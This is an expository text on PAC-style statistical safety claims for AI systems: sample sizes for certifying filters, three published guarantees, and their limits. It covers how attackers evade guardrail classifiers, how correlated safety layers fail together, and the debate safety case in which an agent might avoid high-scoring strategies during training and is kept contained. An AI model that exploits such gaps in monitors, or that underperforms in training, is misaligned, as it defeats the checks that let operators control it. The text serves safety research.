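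The argument assumes that the class contains the true reward function. Noise and long sequences of decisions require further conditions. In 2017, *Unifying PAC and Regret* described a major open challenge for theory that aims to be useful at large scale: function approximation when the class contains no perfect function.

### What a bad step can cost

Strehl and colleagues state that PAC-MDP does not limit when the agent acts badly or how badly. An agent may behave well for a year and then act badly when it reaches a state it has never seen. With γ = 0.99, one bad step can mean a loss of value anywhere from just over 0.1 to 100, and all such steps count the same.

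Irreversible harm can lower the number of bad steps, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. Suppose one action permanently deletes every account, and all rewards are zero afterward. Every policy then has value zero, so no later step is bad. An agent that deletes everything on its first step has only one bad step in total.

A more careful PAC-MDP algorithm than R-MAX would have the same problem. Suppose every familiar action gives a reward of 0.5, and there is one untried button. In one MDP, pressing it leads to a reward of 1 forever, and in another to 0 forever. An agent that never presses it in the first MDP has a value of 50 when nearly 100 is possible, so every step is bad. A PAC-MDP agent must therefore press it there with probability at least 1 − δ. The two MDPs look identical until the agent presses the button, so it is just as likely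 to press it in the second, where the loss is permanent.

Some guarantees exclude such traps by assumption. Zurek and Chen's bound for average reward depends on the *diameter* of the MDP, which is the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the agent takes the best route. If the diameter is finite, the agent can always return to a state it has left. It can still do a lot of harm before it returns, and a person whose account it wrongly suspended may not feel that restoring the account undoes the damage.

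Methods for *safe exploration* instead limit which actions the agent may try. One approach starts from actions already known to be safe and assumes that similar actions cause similar harm. Suppose the operator measures harm separately from reward and sets a limit of 1. A one-day suspension has a harm of 0.4, and each extra day adds at most 0.1. The agent may then try suspensions of up to seven days. If a seven-day suspension causes a harm of only 0.5, the agent may try up to twelve days.

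To use this method, the operator needs a safe starting point, reliable measurements of harm and a correct upper bound on how fast harm can increase. For decisions with lasting effects, the agent also needs a safe way back from each new state. Even then, it may miss the best policy. If a 30-day suspension would work best but everything between 15 and 25 days is harmful, the agent cannot safely reach 30 days in small steps. If harm jumps at nine days, contrary to the assumed bound, the agent may discover this only by suspending someone for nine days.

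## Writing a statistical safety claim in this form

A safety claim about an AI system has to cover cases that nobody has tested. No finite number of tests can show that a filter never fails, because a filter that fails on a share p of messages still passes m independent tests with probability (1 − p)^m, which is above zero for any p below 1. Like a PAC guarantee, the claim therefore has to tolerate some failure rate, ε, and some probability, δ, that the tests missed the failures, and it has to name the population over which the failure rate is measured.

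A safety claim also needs an absolute limit on the failure rate, but the agnostic guarantee only limits how far the risk can exceed L*. Safety claims depend instead on a guarantee that Sterkenburg treats separately and calls "what-you-see-is-what-you-get", under which the error rate on the sample indicates the true risk.

### The parts of a claim

Anyone who wants to check such a claim needs to know:

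- which event counts as a failure, and who decides whether it has happened,
- the distribution of cases that the claim covers,
- how the examples came from that distribution,
- the predictor, or the class that the search covered, and when the operator fixed it,
- the number of examples and the number of failures among them,
- ε and δ.

For the message filter, a complete claim could read as follows.

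> A failure is a message on which the filter disagrees with the majority of three reviewers, who apply the policy of 1 March. The population is all messages sent on the service in April. The operator drew 222,498 of them independently and uniformly at random. Before the draw, the operator fixed the 99 features and the class of linear filters with 32 bits per parameter. The trained filter has no failures on the sample. Its failure rate in the population is therefore at most 1%, according to a method that gives a false limit for at most one sample in 1,000.

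If an automatic judge replaces the reviewers, the sample limits only how often the filter disagrees with that judge. If the judge and the reviewers differ on 3% of messages, the filter may differ from the reviewers on up to 4%. Extending the claim to May requires assuming that May's traffic resembles April's. If the sample contains only messages that users reported, and users report 2% of messages, the claim places no limit on errors in the other 98%.

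If the operator also used the sample to choose the 99 features from 3,000 candidates, the same mistake-free result supports a limit of 1.2%. With only 100,000 messages and the original class, the limit is 2.2%. A single mistake among the 222,498 messages requires a different formula but raises the limit by less than 0.004 percentage points. A limit of 0.1% would take about 2.2 million messages without a mistake. An operator who publishes a new claim every month for five years makes 60 claims, and at this δ the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 6%.

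### The cost of rare failures

For some failures, such as letting through a credible death threat, 1% is far too high. Suppose the operator wants to show that a filter fixed in advance does this on fewer than one message in a million. If the true rate is p, setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^m, equal to δ gives

m ≈ ln(1/δ)/p = 6.91/0.000001,

or about 6.9 million trials, all without a failure. A reviewer who checks one message every 30 seconds would need about 57,600 hours. One failure raises the requirement to 9.2 million trials, and two raise it to 11.2 million.

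The filter is also unlikely to pass unless its true failure rate is far below the claimed one. A filter with a true failure rate of one in a million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through 6.9 million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 66 million.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the same calculation to the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Their interval has both a lower and an upper limit, so each gets half of the failure probability. An upper limit of one in a million then takes about 7.6 million responses to that prompt. The researchers point out that the lower limit from sampling is usually zero when harmful responses are very rare. The sample then cannot distinguish a model that is never harmful from one that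 is harmful very rarely. The result applies only to the prompt tested, and a claim about prompts in general requires a fresh random prompt for each trial.

If the same messages are also used to select the filter, more are needed, and the increase depends on the capacity of the class. For a rate of one in a million, the bound based on counting the stored linear filters requires 2.2 billion messages. The optimal order of growth, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, gives 107 million before constants, compared with 6.9 million for a filter fixed in advance. Devroye and Lugosi's lower bound implies that no learner can guarantee this rate with fewer than about 8.25 million messages.

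Some cases fall between a program fixed in advance and a large neural network. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) states the Occam bound with a prior probability for each program instead of a description length. A program with a prior probability of one in a million needs 20.7 million examples without a mistake, three times as many as a program fixed in advance. For a large neural network, the capacity term is usually so big that training on one sample and running the 6.9 million trials on another takes fewer examples.

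### Three published guarantees

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* certifies language models that judge whether another model's response to a prompt is safe. A failure is a judgement that differs from the true label. The population consists of prompts from a fixed source and responses from a fixed model with fixed settings and instructions. The researchers tuned five judges on four benchmarks of 792 to 300,567 labelled examples and set δ = 0.05.

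The paper uses the same examples for tuning and certification, so the Occam bound has to account for the search. The shortest description of a tuned part that it works through is 80 bits long. On the largest benchmark, the most compressed judges have certified error limits of 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model. A standard tuning method on that benchmark produces descriptions of 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and its certified error limit is 100%, which does not rule out any error rate.

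The short description fairly measures capacity only if the judge was independent of the examples before tuning. The benchmarks are standard test sets for such models, and the researchers say only that they are not aware that the original training data included them. If it did, the sample influenced billions of parameters that the bound treats as fixed in advance. This independence assumption seems the hardest in the claim to check, because outsiders rarely have a full list of a model's training data.

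Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give a guarantee about a method for training chatbots. The method trains a chatbot on part of the data, then uses held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence limit on the average harm score of its responses. A second model, trained on human comparisons of responses, assigns the scores. If the limit is above a set threshold, the method returns no chatbot. The probability that it returns a chatbot whose true average harm score is above the threshold is at most δ. In one experiment, the researchers used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test.

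In another, they set δ = 0.1 and ran the method 30 times, and it never returned an unsafe chatbot. With no failures, 30 independent trials would support a failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the theorem's 10%. The trials resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The theorem also assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption if the scores have known bounds.

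The safety claim depends mostly on the harm score. Scores can be negative, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If one response in 100 scores 99 and the rest score −1, the average is zero, and the chatbot meets a threshold of zero.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify text from a language model supervised by a guardrail model, which estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. The system rewrites any passage that looks too risky. The researchers measure the average risk on a calibration sample and calculate an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. An average risk of 1% over 1,000 responses gives a limit of about 1.9% for δ = 0.05. If every response has a risk of zero, the formula reduces to the one for zero failures. An operator who tests several settings has to divide δ among them.

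Here the guardrail's estimate defines what counts as harm. If the guardrail does not detect some kind of threat, the system will neither rewrite such threats nor count them as failures. Human reviewers could then find a much higher rate of harm than the certified 1.9%. Having reviewers label a random sample of the final responses would fix this, and the same formula would apply to their labels.

### The dispute over their use

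Supporters of such claims value them because others can check the number and challenge the listed assumptions. Chittepu and colleagues argue that with an earlier training method, which had no such test, nobody could tell beforehand whether a given threshold or amount of data would produce a safe model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical claim to identify missing evidence. The sketch argues that an AI research agent, trained by having two AI systems debate each other's answers, is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, but it gives no value for ε. Writing out the argument showed that it depends on proof that the agent is not avoiding high-scoring strategies during training, which the researchers say they do not yet know how to get.

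Critics object that message traffic changes after testing. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. The guarantee can be adjusted for a change of known size. If no kind of message becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate grows at most tenfold. An operator who wants to stay below 1% after such a change has to show a rate below 0.1% beforehand, which takes about 2.2 million messages instead of 222,498. If up to 5% of future traffic may be of an entirely new kind, the operator has to add five percentage points to the limit, and more data will not reduce that addition. If nobody can limit the change, the only remedy is a new sample. For a fixed predictor, this means labelling and testing again, and the traffic may have changed again by the time that is done.

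*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that PAC theory does not apply directly to agents built on language models, because each step depends on the earlier ones. One answer is to treat a whole run of the agent as a single example and count it as a failure if any step was unsafe. Independent runs then satisfy the independence assumption, even if the steps within each run depend on one another. The 6.9 million trials must then be 6.9 million complete runs.

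The same paper warns that safety layers may fail together if they use the same language model. About 6,900 trials without a failure are enough to show that a layer misses at most one harmful message in 1,000. If two such layers fail independently, multiplying their rates gives a combined miss rate of at most one in a million, but if they miss the same messages, the combined rate could still be one in 1,000. The operator can avoid assuming independence by testing both layers together, but that again requires 6.9 million trials.

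Adversaries are a harder problem because they can choose the distribution of inputs after the test. A test set can include attacks, and one of the benchmarks for the certified judges consists entirely of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The certificate then covers attackers who choose from the same collection of attacks with the same frequencies. It can also cover repeated attempts, but keeping the chance of any success in 10,000 independent attempts below 1% requires a failure rate of at most about one in a million. However large the test sample, an attacker who finds one message that gets through can keep sending it, and the failure rate on that attacker's messages is then 100%, even if the rate in the tested population is one in a million.

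A guarantee against the worst case has to cover every input. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses formal verification to look for such guarantees, proving statements about whole regions of a classifier's internal representation instead of sampling from them. All the guardrail classifiers it tested had regions where harmful content could pass. A classifier can have such regions and still have high average accuracy, because inputs from the test population may rarely or never fall in them.

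Valiant's original model does give a guarantee about every input. If the operator swaps the two labels, the model requires a filter that never passes a harmful message. Hanneke and colleagues show that fewer classes are learnable under this requirement. The true rule must also belong exactly to the class. If the class is linear filters and the true rule differs from every one of them on even a few inputs, the guarantee no longer holds, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

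Another way to deal with the worst case is to limit the damage from each failure. Buhl and colleagues do this by keeping their agent in an isolated data centre, resetting it regularly and retraining it as it works. They assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, then argue that an unacceptable outcome would take more errors than ε allows. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes about 100 errors, so the argument holds only if 100 coordinated bad actions cannot cause a disaster. That depends on the data centre's security, which the error rate does not help to establish. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument fails where even a few errors can cause large harm.
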